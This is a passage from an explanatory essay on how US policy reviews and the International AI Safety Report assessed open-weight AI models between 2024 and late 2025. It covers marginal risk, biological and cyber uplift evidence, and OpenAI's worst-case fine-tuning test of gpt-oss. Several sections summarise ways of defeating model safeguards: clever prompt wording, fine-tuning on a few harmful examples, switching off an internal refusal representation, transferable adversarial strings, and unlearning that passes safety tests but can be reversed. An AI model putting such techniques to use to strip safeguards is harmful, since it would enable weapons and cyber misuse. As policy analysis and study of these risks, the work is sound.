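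NTIA proposed that the government monitor risks by collecting evidence through audits, research and a list of risks, each with its own warning signs. Closed models would serve as an early warning, because what they can do today is a good guide to what open models will do later. NTIA called the delay between the two the "policymaking runway". If open models trail by a year, officials have about a year to respond to a dangerous new ability before it appears in a model anyone can download. They might respond by restricting access to certain models, controlling the physical materials needed for a weapon, or improving email filters.

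An appendix illustrates how this could work for a weapon that a person might build with a model's help. Officials would track how much expertise the person still needs and how hard the materials are to obtain. If success required a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If a specialised master's degree were enough and a specialist supplier sold the materials without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the materials or certain models. If an average adult could succeed even though the materials were heavily regulated, the listed option is to restrict the models.

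Because these thresholds are based on what a person can do with a model, a long series of small improvements would eventually cross them. NTIA's definition of marginal risk is based on how much a model adds to earlier releases, so the appendix deals with the moving-baseline problem better. But NTIA also wrote that the federal government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

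## January 2025: the first full report gives open-weight models a chapter

The interim report had declined to assess the overall effect of open models. Eight months later, the first full report gave the subject its own section, and Bengio lists it among the added topics in his foreword. Section 2.4 is about eight pages long and closes the chapter on risks, after 13 sections on particular dangers such as cyberattacks, bias and job losses. It describes how open release can raise or lower many of those dangers, but does not conclude whether open release does more good than harm overall.

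### A new term and a scale of openness

The interim report had called any model with public weights "open-source". The full report called such models "open-weight" and kept "open-source" for a stricter sense, while noting disagreement about how many other components a developer must publish to meet it. The report focused on weights because many of the risks of open release come from the weights alone.

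People disagreed at the time about how to define open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. According to the *AI Action Summit AI Openness Report* by OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, critics objected to how the definition handled data disclosure. The Free Software Foundation was drafting its own statement, and a new group, the Open Source Alliance, launched an "Open Weights Definition" at the Paris summit.

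The full report also introduced the seven-level scale of access that the 2026 report reused with newer examples. It adapted the scale from a 2024 article in *Science* by Bommasani and colleagues, and compared each level with ordinary software. A fully closed model is like a hedge fund's private trading algorithm, and a model behind a website is like Google Docs. An open-weight model is like Microsoft Word, which runs on the user's own computer, and a fully open one is like Linux. The Word comparison is misleading in one respect, because people who download a model's weights can fine-tune it, while people who buy Word cannot easily change how it works.

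The report sometimes applies its labels inconsistently. Section 2.4 calls GPT-4o "partially open" because the public can use it through ChatGPT, but section 3.2.1 describes ChatGPT as "fully closed". The section on the environment calls Google's Gemma 2 models "open source". A single scale also has no exact place for a model whose developer publishes the weights and training code but not the data. OpenUK reports growing support for judging code, weights and data separately, which would avoid this problem. Presenting the report in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that openness is "not a black and white thing" and started with the many levels of access.

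### The benefits

The report's case for open weights begins with cost. It cites an estimate that Google spent $191 million on computing power to train one Gemini model, and a projection that the most expensive training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Most companies, universities and governments cannot pay that. If they can download a finished model, they can adapt it to their own needs and depend less on a few large technology firms. More people can also look for flaws in it. The report argues that these benefits grow as developers share more, including access to the computing power needed to run the model, without which the weights are of little use.

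Section 3.3, on assessing risks, repeats the interim report's point that outside researchers need the weights for some of their work, and adds that some companies gave evaluators only a few days with a new model before launch. Open release solves this only for the models that developers choose to release. For the leading closed models, the report describes other proposals, such as legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and secure computing environments that would also hide the audit's details from the company.

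Section 2.3.2, on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, gives a less optimistic view of open release than section 2.4. Researchers who cannot afford to train a model tend to rely on open-weight ones, but these come mostly from countries with strong digital infrastructure and often handle non-Western languages poorly. Copyright and privacy restrictions also limit what people can build with them. The section lists open-sourcing prominent models among several efforts to close the gap, none of which had yet succeeded. Users of a free model also still need chips, and a single top-end chip cost $20,000–30,000 in November 2024.

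### The risks

The main risk the report identifies is deliberate misuse by people who remove an open model's safeguards. How much this adds to the danger depends on how well closed models' safeguards work, and other parts of the report suggest they worked badly. Users consistently got around them "with relative ease" by wording their requests cleverly. In one experiment, researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed-weight model, by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. If criminals can already get what they want from a closed model, an open one of equal ability adds less danger, but the closed model's developer can still close an account or fix a weakness once it notices the abuse.

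Section 3.4.1, on training safer models, gives a reason to expect the difference between open and closed models to grow. Researchers had found in 2024 that language models have a simple internal representation of refusing harmful requests, which someone with the weights can locate and switch off. Other researchers were using the same kind of knowledge to build defences. The report says further progress might favour the defenders of closed models, because attackers cannot reach their internals.

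Open models can also make closed ones less safe. The report cites a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, who used open models to generate strings of text that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Many of the same strings worked on closed chatbots.

Another risk is that a flaw in an open model, such as a bias, passes into every product built on it and stays there unless people install a corrected version. The report mentions closer outside scrutiny as an advantage of open models, but says it helps correct flaws "in future releases", which does little for people still using the old version.

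The report treats the irreversibility of release as a fact and mentions no dispute about it. It notes that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, fits on a USB stick. Closed models can leak too, and someone reportedly leaked that same model shortly before Meta released it. The report therefore advises developers of closed models to take many of the same precautions.

### A consensus on the method

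Section 2.4 declares only one consensus. It says that since the interim report "high-level consensus has emerged" that people should evaluate the risks of greater openness in terms of marginal risk. The executive summary repeats this. The consensus covers how to measure the risk, but not how large it is or whether developers should release their most capable models.

The writers cite three documents from 2024 for this consensus: NTIA's review for the US government; *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Bateman and colleagues whose subtitle includes the phrase "emerging consensus"; and *Open Horizons*, by Elizabeth Seger and O'Dell for the British think tank Demos. Seger also co-wrote the Carnegie paper and helped write the safety report, so the three documents are less independent than they look. All three also come from American or British institutions, which is a narrow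 basis for an international consensus.

There are still good reasons to think the two camps had moved closer. Seger had led the 2023 paper that argued for holding some models back, and Meta and Mozilla, which favour open release, had supported the marginal-risk approach in their comments to NTIA. Experts from 30 countries could also comment on drafts of the safety report.

The agreement does not settle which baseline to use for marginal risk. Section 2.4 mentions closed models and existing technology, but the report's glossary entry for the term gives only technology other than AI as an example. Two experts could therefore accept the method and still reach opposite conclusions.

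### Mixed results, and few of them

The International AI Safety Report cites different results for different harms. For biological weapons, it repeats the early finding that chatbots from 2023 gave no clear advantage over the internet. For sexual images, it states that "several studies" have shown that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant increase, both in images of adults who did not consent and in images of child abuse. It cites two reports from 2023, one by the company Graphika and one by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff for the child-protection group Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory.

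The claim about images is stronger than the report's own chapter on fake content supports. That chapter says that reliable statistics on such images are lacking, that most accounts are anecdotal and that victims often stay silent out of embarrassment. The report gives good evidence that people use open image models for this purpose and that the harm is serious, but much weaker evidence of how far the total has risen and how much of the rise would have happened without open models.

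The biological studies have a different limitation. They are uplift studies, which test the effect of having AI at all, not the difference between an open model and a closed one. If a chatbot gives no advantage over the internet, publishing its weights probably adds little danger. If it does give an advantage, these studies cannot show how much of the danger would come from publishing the weights.

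The report acknowledges that "[m]ost current research does not evaluate the marginal risk of open models," so few experts had yet used the method they had agreed on. It also says that decisions about regulating open models have no single correct answer, and that governments and institutions with different priorities will reach different conclusions.

### Risk that builds up over successive releases

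Section 2.4 discusses the danger that small increases in risk add up, which it calls a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies. It warns that someone could inadvertently release an unacceptably dangerous model in this way, although better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

Their remedy is for companies or regulators to decide how much risk is tolerable before making comparisons, and to keep that limit stable. Such an absolute threshold would solve the problem of the moving baseline if someone set and enforced it, but the writers propose no figure. In section 3.1 they note that AI companies often decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. They also describe the weaknesses of the available measures. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure but an unreliable guide to risk, and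 tests of a model's abilities do not fully assess the harm it might do. Özcan and colleagues later compared developers and jurisdictions and found large differences in safety practices and no commonly adopted standards.

The warning is also easy to miss, because it appears in the body of section 2.4 but not in the section's key points or the executive summary. A minister who read only the summary would learn that experts favour judging models by marginal risk, but not that the method needs a fixed limit to be safe.

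### Competition and market concentration

The report describes the effect of open weights on competition as a key evidence gap. It predicts that, in the short term, open models will help small companies that build products but cannot afford to train a model. To indicate the possible scale, it cites a study for the European Commission by Blind and colleagues (2021), which estimated that about €1 billion of investment in open-source software in 2018 brought the EU economy €65–95 billion. The report says open-weight AI might have a similar impact if developers release it under an open-source licence. The analogy is loose because many open-weight models lack such a licence and a large model costs much more to run than most software.

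In the longer term, open release may strengthen the large companies that do it. Other developers build on a popular free model until its owner's tools become the industry standard. The writers thought this was happening with Llama. The owner can also copy outside improvements into its own products for free and recruit people who already know its technology. The writers conclude that open weights will probably increase competition among companies that make AI applications, but they cannot tell whether competition will rise or fall among the companies that develop the underlying models.

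The report's separate section on market concentration does not discuss open weights, but it reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control 67% of cloud computing. A small company that downloads a free model depends less on the model's developer, but it may still have to rent computers from one of these three to run it.

That section also repeats the interim report's warning about faults in models that many organisations share. According to section 3.2.1, a small number of models, both open and closed, already reach many millions of users, so a popular open model could also be a common point of failure.

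### Rules that open weights make hard to enforce

The report advises legislators to consider, before they regulate, that some policies that work for closed models fail for open ones. Its main example is watermarking, which means hiding a signal in AI-generated text or images so that software can later identify them. The developer of a closed model can add the signal on its own servers, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip that step or remove the signal. The report therefore describes a requirement for robust watermarks in open models as infeasible for now.

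Watermarks are not very secure on closed models either. According to the chapter on fake content, moderately skilled people can usually remove them. They also do little for the victims of fake sexual images, whose reputations may suffer even when everyone knows the images are fake. Open weights therefore weaken an already limited measure. According to the report, restrictions on fine-tuning are also infeasible for open models.

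Researchers were working on technical alternatives. One idea was to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database that the model consults, and to publish only the model. Tamirisa and colleagues, along with several other groups, explored another idea, which was to train a model to work badly after someone tampers with its weights. The report judged these methods immature. The tamper-resistant ones, in particular, made models less efficient, less stable or worse at harmless tasks.

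Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a technique called machine unlearning. Section 3.4.1 reports that current methods often suppress the knowledge without removing it, so a model can pass a safety test and then regain the knowledge after someone modifies it. This is especially serious for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

### The evidence on hacking and biological weapons

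The chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons cover evidence up to December 2024, and it had become more worrying since the interim report. The report gives these results, among others:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws in a US government competition | 21% (GPT-4o) | 79% (o1) |
| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 10% (Claude 3 Opus) | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
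| OpenAI's hacking exercises at high-school level | 20% | 43% |
| Answering questions about the release of biological weapons | 15% (GPT-4o) | 80% (o1) |
| Laboratory instructions that evaluators preferred to those of people with PhDs | 55% (GPT-4) | 80% (o1) |
| Finding errors in laboratory plans | 57% | 73% (o1) |

All the models named in the table are closed-weight. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem step by step before it answers.

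The chapter on hacking describes the risk as growing but still limited. Google had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which its developers then fixed. On Cybench, however, models without guidance failed every task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. OpenAI rated o1 a low risk for hacking.

The writers thought AI would favour attackers over defenders only under certain conditions. One is that attackers have access to the best AI while some defenders, such as small businesses and hospitals, do not. Open weights could help both sides, by giving attackers a tool that nobody supervises and poorer defenders one they can afford. The chapter does not discuss these effects. It mentions the release of weights only as a difficult trade-off and refers readers to section 2.4.

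The results on biological weapons were more alarming. Evaluators rated o1's plans above those of experts with PhDs in 72% of cases, and the plans included details the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and raised its risk rating from "low" to "medium". A year earlier, RAND and OpenAI had found no clear benefit from AI in their experiments.

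These were still tests of plans and answers. OpenAI did not examine whether o1 would help novices, and nobody had published a trial in which novices did laboratory work with a model's help. The model also left out important safety information, such as when a step would produce an explosive, so a novice following its instructions might have had a serious accident. It scored 100% and 80% on simulated tasks about mass production and delivery, but OpenAI did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how realistic the tasks were.

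The report connects biology to open weights mainly through models trained on biological or chemical data, which can design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. These models are often open-weight and need less computing power than large chatbots. Their outputs are hard to filter because designs for a medicine and a toxin can look much alike. Some developers instead left data on dangerous viruses out of the training. Other researchers then fine-tuned such models on the missing data for beneficial purposes, which showed that anyone with the weights and the data can reverse the precaution. The report also describes strong pressure within the scientific community to release such models openly. It warns that "there may be little that can be done" if someone discovers a dangerous ability in a tool that is already public.

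The report makes no comparable link for chatbots. The rising scores came from closed models, and section 2.4 does not estimate how far open models trailed them. NTIA had considered that gap crucial because it determines how long governments have to prepare.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the first responses

The report covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. In January 2025, shortly before the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it presented as comparable to o1 in mathematics and coding. Anyone could now download a model of the same general type as o1, the model behind the report's most worrying results. The release made the delay between closed and open models look short, although it did not prove that R1 was as good as o1 at biology.

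Bengio added a note on developments since the deadline, but it is mostly about o3, a newer closed model from OpenAI. He mentions R1 in one sentence, as evidence that researchers were making reasoning models cheaper to run, and does not say that its weights were public. He also tells readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers finished.

Advocates of open release saw R1 as a success for their cause. OpenUK praised DeepSeek's detailed documentation, which let Hugging Face start work almost immediately on a fully open version, and called this "iterative innovation in action". It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Hugging Face's project illustrates the research benefits described in section 2.4, but also a limit of open weights, since Hugging Face had to reconstruct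 parts of the training process that DeepSeek had not published.

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published Özcan's paper, later took a more cautious view in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* It wrote that the safety report had warned that future open-weight releases were likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments. Section 2.4 only lists both as potential misuses, without estimating how likely they are. The Centre also objected that developers judge the safety of their own releases against a moving target and without external oversight. Section 2.4 had already called for a stable limit on risk, in line with the first half of that objection, but did not specify who should set it.

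## October 2025: stronger evidence on misuse and the first update

The most worrying results in the January 2025 report came from OpenAI's o1, a closed-weight model, and DeepSeek had just published the weights of a similar model. By October, the best models typically reasoned step by step, and three leading companies had each released a model with extra protections against its use for weapons. In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio wrote that a yearly report could not keep pace with such changes. The update covers developments since the full report was completed in late 2024. It presents stronger evidence on misuse than the January report did, but barely discusses what that evidence means for open-weight models.

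### Gains from step-by-step reasoning

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in this case by rewarding a model for reaching correct solutions, and let them use more computing power on each question. Bengio attributes most of the year's progress to these techniques rather than to larger models. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Other scores also rose quickly:

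| Measure | Best models in 2024 | Best models by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions in over 100 subjects | Under 5% (early 2024) | About 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | About 40% (late 2024) | Over 60% |
| Length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs | 18 minutes | Over 2 hours |

The update also gives reasons to distrust such scores. Some models' training data included test questions, and in one study scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. In a simulation of a small software firm, the best AI agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks. This gap between test scores and practical usefulness also matters for the evidence on weapons, much of which consists of test scores.

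### Protections adopted as a precaution

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter rules, which it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed these rules, but its safety policy requires them unless the company has established that a model is far enough below a danger threshold.

The protections include software that checks requests and answers in real time and blocks a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around these checks so that it can close the gaps. The protections also include more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a large file, this makes them harder to steal unnoticed.

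OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use other software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) puts the model in the "High" category for biology and chemistry, which covers models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but chose the category because its previous models were already close to the threshold and several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

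The change in category reflected caution more than a jump in ability. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, found that the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. An OpenAI staff member said that releasing ChatGPT Agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

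Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. The company was testing whether the model could significantly help someone with few resources cause a mass-casualty event. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge to trigger an early warning, but that the company needed more tests to decide whether it could give that much help. In the meantime, Google DeepMind monitored use of the model and could restrict or close abusive accounts.

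### What "could not rule out" establishes

Bengio writes that Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out dangerous abilities. This claim makes sense only in light of how the companies test. Many of their tests check whether a model can correctly answer questions about things a weapon-maker would need to know. Google DeepMind explains that the information in its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that fails such a test probably cannot help much, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

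By mid-2025 the best models were passing many of these tests. The companies' "could not rule out" statements therefore show that they had lost much of their earlier evidence of safety, but do not show whether any of the models would enable a novice to make a weapon or how much they would raise the chance of an attempt succeeding.

The companies also judged their own models against thresholds they had set themselves. Google DeepMind withheld details of its attack scenarios to prevent misuse, which also makes its conclusion hard for outsiders to check. Still, all three companies accepted extra cost and some wrongly blocked requests rather than wait for proof. Seger and colleagues had reasoned similarly in 2023, favouring caution while evidence was missing.

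### Biology: tests of knowledge

The update includes a result from the Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, which asks how to solve laboratory problems. Bengio reports that current language models, drawing on knowledge that virologists consider rare, did better than 94% of the experts who took the test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

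The 94% figure is a ranking, not the share of questions the models answered correctly. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses part of the test on another model, describes it as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

In OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Agent, whether models outperformed experts depended on the test. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. On multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people rarely write down, every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts. None reached 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers.

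SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, gave ChatGPT Agent 15 virology test questions that o3 usually got wrong, and ChatGPT Agent did no better than o3. On ten questions that required an extensive search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. The gain came from finding and combining published information, and web access is useful to people with an open-weight model for the same reason.

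### Biology: trials with people

Trials with people measure uplift more directly. The update gives little detail on them, but a month earlier Anthropic had described several of its own in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans.

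Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. Anthropic contrasts this with RAND's earlier experiment, which had a similar design and found no significant difference. The precision of Anthropic's result is hard to judge because its article omits the number of participants. The result is still a clear warning about open release, because publishing the weights of an equally capable model would give everyone the kind of access that Anthropic gave only to its participants.

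Anthropic had also tested practical work in a 2024 laboratory trial, in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped. However, eight people are too few to detect anything but an enormous effect, and the internet-only group did so well that Claude had little room to improve on its results. Anthropic took that group's success as a hint that a lack of hands-on skill may hold novices back less than many experts think. That is a reasonable guess for basic procedures, but the trial provided little evidence about difficult ones. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger trial to find out.

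OpenAI had also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse requests. The specialists thought it would mainly help people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and good judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. They were more worried about a resourceful beginner who kept trying. These are informed opinions, since nobody in this exercise attempted the laboratory work.

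The update describes no actual attack in which AI helped someone make or use a biological weapon. It says that AI "could soon assist" users to develop such weapons, but that the evidence is limited and contested, and many studies lack peer review or independent replication. It cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues, on the dispute over whether current systems would help realistic attackers much. However, the chapter's opening summary states that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological and cyber threats. The more cautious "could soon assist" fits the evidence better.

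### Cyberattacks: tests and real misuse

AI had also become better at finding flaws in software. The US defence research agency DARPA held a competition in which AI searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. According to Bengio, the AI found 77% of them and repaired 61%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged it at least 95% likely that AI would make hacking more effective and efficient by 2027. In some cases, organisations already had only days to fix a flaw after it became public.

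Carrying out a whole attack was much harder for the models. ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's earlier models could not complete an attack on a simulated company network, even when OpenAI gave them a rough plan. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved all 13 medium-difficulty tasks in Google DeepMind's test of autonomous hacking, but only three of the 13 hard ones. Bengio concludes that the main near-term threat is people carrying out attacks with AI's help.

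Unlike in biology, there were reports of real misuse in cybersecurity. AI companies had found state-linked and criminal groups using their models to study known software flaws, write code for hacking tools and develop ways to avoid detection. The police agency Europol reported a rise in language models built for crime, which made it easier for people to start committing crimes. These reports do not show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

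Much of this evidence also exists only because companies can see what happens on their own servers. Nobody has comparable records of what people do with open-weight models on private computers. If fewer cases of misuse are documented for these models, that may be because fewer people are able to notice them.

It remained unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. But most attacks involve several steps, and each step gives the defender a chance to detect the attack. The update does not discuss how releasing a model's weights publicly would affect this balance.

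### What the update says about open weights

The First Key Update does not assess the risks or benefits of open-weight models. It cites papers about several of them, including R1 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but only as evidence on subjects such as reasoning. It cites the documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, only on the ability to process longer documents. The update was short and covered capabilities and some of their consequences. The second update, published a month later, covered safeguards and the gap between open and closed models.

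The evidence in the first update posed a problem for open release because most of the protections that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google added, such as checking requests and closing abusive accounts, work only on a hosted model. A downloaded copy would keep little more than its refusal training, which people can undo.

Anthropic guards the weights of Claude Opus 4 because anyone who stole them would have the model without its other protections. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone that same access. If a developer is unsure whether its model is dangerous, it can host the model with restrictions and loosen them later, as Anthropic said it might do if further tests were reassuring. A developer that publishes the weights cannot do this.

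In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the open-weight reasoning models released in summer 2025 as "knocking on the door" of the best closed ones. AISI later pointed out that irreversible release makes a downloaded model a dependable base for other people's work, because providers cannot change or withdraw it.

As in January, the added danger of open release depended on how well the safeguards on hosted models worked, and Bengio reports that users could still get past many of them.

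### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model performed nearly as well as o3 on a test of health conversations. OpenAI thought open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not add protections or revoke anyone's access after release.

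Developers had usually tested whether an open model, as released, refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead studied how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if a skilled attacker modified it. They trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

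They compared the modified versions with o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: an updated R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The results were as follows:

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than R1 |
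| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Problems with unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's biology tests, on average | About the same | About 3–5 points higher than R1 |
| Hacking exercises | Lower | Not tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available in open models, but did not significantly advance it. The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

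These findings helped OpenAI decide to release the model. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified versions did not reach the High category in biology, chemistry or hacking.

The study improved on testing only the released version, and it gave other developers an example to follow. The paper also acknowledges weaknesses. The training data was small and incomplete, and the tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous work. The researchers did not modify the other open models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

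OpenAI had also removed hazardous biological content from the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To check the effect of this reduction, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not made the same reduction. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had not made gpt-oss noticeably less capable in that area.

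### Criticism of the gpt-oss study

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to release the weights.

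METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six it considered most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for the High category. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss's published scores came to the level at which OpenAI would have considered it too dangerous.

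The modified gpt-oss may have been only slightly below the High category. The study used o3 as a reference point below High, and the modified gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. But METR notes that o3 was close to the threshold and had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. Placing o3 below High therefore depended heavily on the fourth test, which covered errors in published protocols. An early version of that test overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

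METR also points out that the study covered only attackers with limited resources. It did not cover, for example, the possibility that a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the resulting model, which someone else could then misuse.

OpenAI's decisions in July and August are also in some tension. In July, it put a hosted model in the High category without definitive evidence, partly because small improvements add up. In August, it released an open model partly because the model added little to those already available. OpenAI could reply that its tests had placed gpt-oss below the threshold, even after modification. But the case for a wide margin is stronger for an open model because the developer cannot correct a mistake. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly recommends that developers treat an open model as dangerous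 at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, since more people can modify it and use it without supervision.

Wallace and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Like the January report, they warned that small increases in risk can add up over successive open releases. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for a later release, this time against gpt-oss-120b and other open models of similar ability. The company found that its own open model performed no better than these on biological and chemical tests, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. That may well be correct, but the comparison takes the risk from gpt-oss as given.

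## November 2025: the second update on the narrowing gap and weak safeguards

The First Key Update hardly discussed open-weight models, but the Second Key Update, published on 25 November 2025, made them one of its six highlights. It said that they now trailed the best closed-weight models by "less than a year", and that this was "shifting the risk landscape". The press release from Bengio's office, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), highlighted only three findings, including that "the open-source gap is closing", although the reports themselves had switched from "open-source" to "open-weight" in January.

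The chapter on technical safeguards discusses this highlight in about a page. It lists benefits of open-weight models for research on AI's capabilities and security, and for access, transparency and reproducibility. It also says that developers of closed models often adopt techniques and safety practices from open ones, and that open models benefit from improvements in closed ones. It gives no figures for these claims. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, notes that most people agree that open models help research but that few have studied how. It analyses more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights. Much of the safeguards research cited in the update also relies on such access, because researchers can't test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning without a model to fine-tune.

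### How researchers measure the gap

The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed-weight ones. To measure it, researchers give many models the same tests and plot the best closed-weight and open-weight scores so far as two lines over time. The horizontal distance between the lines is the delay in months, and the vertical distance is the difference in scores on a given date.

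The research group Epoch AI measured the gap in October 2025 with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.6, close to the 140.6 of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, which put R1 about five months behind. R1 was also about 10 points behind GPT-5, which led the index with 150.0 by October. Over the whole period studied, open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

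That average depends partly on how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. Because the scores are noisy, it counts a model as having caught up once the remaining difference is not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. A stricter rule would produce a longer delay. The gap also varied widely over time. For a while before OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, there was no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

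The update cites two earlier sources instead of this estimate, which was less than four weeks old. One is a November 2024 report by Epoch AI, which examined benchmark results and the computing power used to train hundreds of models released since 2018. The report's lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

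The other source is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, whose lead author, Nestor Maslej, was also one of the update's writers. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The best closed model's rating was 8.04% higher than the best open model's in January 2024, but only 1.70% higher in February 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point. If the ratings were around 1,300, the closed model would have won about 65% of direct comparisons at the start and about 53% at the end.

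"Less than a year" therefore rests on an estimate of about a year that was itself a year old, together with evidence that the difference in scores had since shrunk. The claim was probably right, but it was a cautious summary of the evidence available by November 2025:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Benchmarks and training computing power | About a year |
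| Epoch AI, February 2025 | Graduate-level science questions | 20 percentage points |
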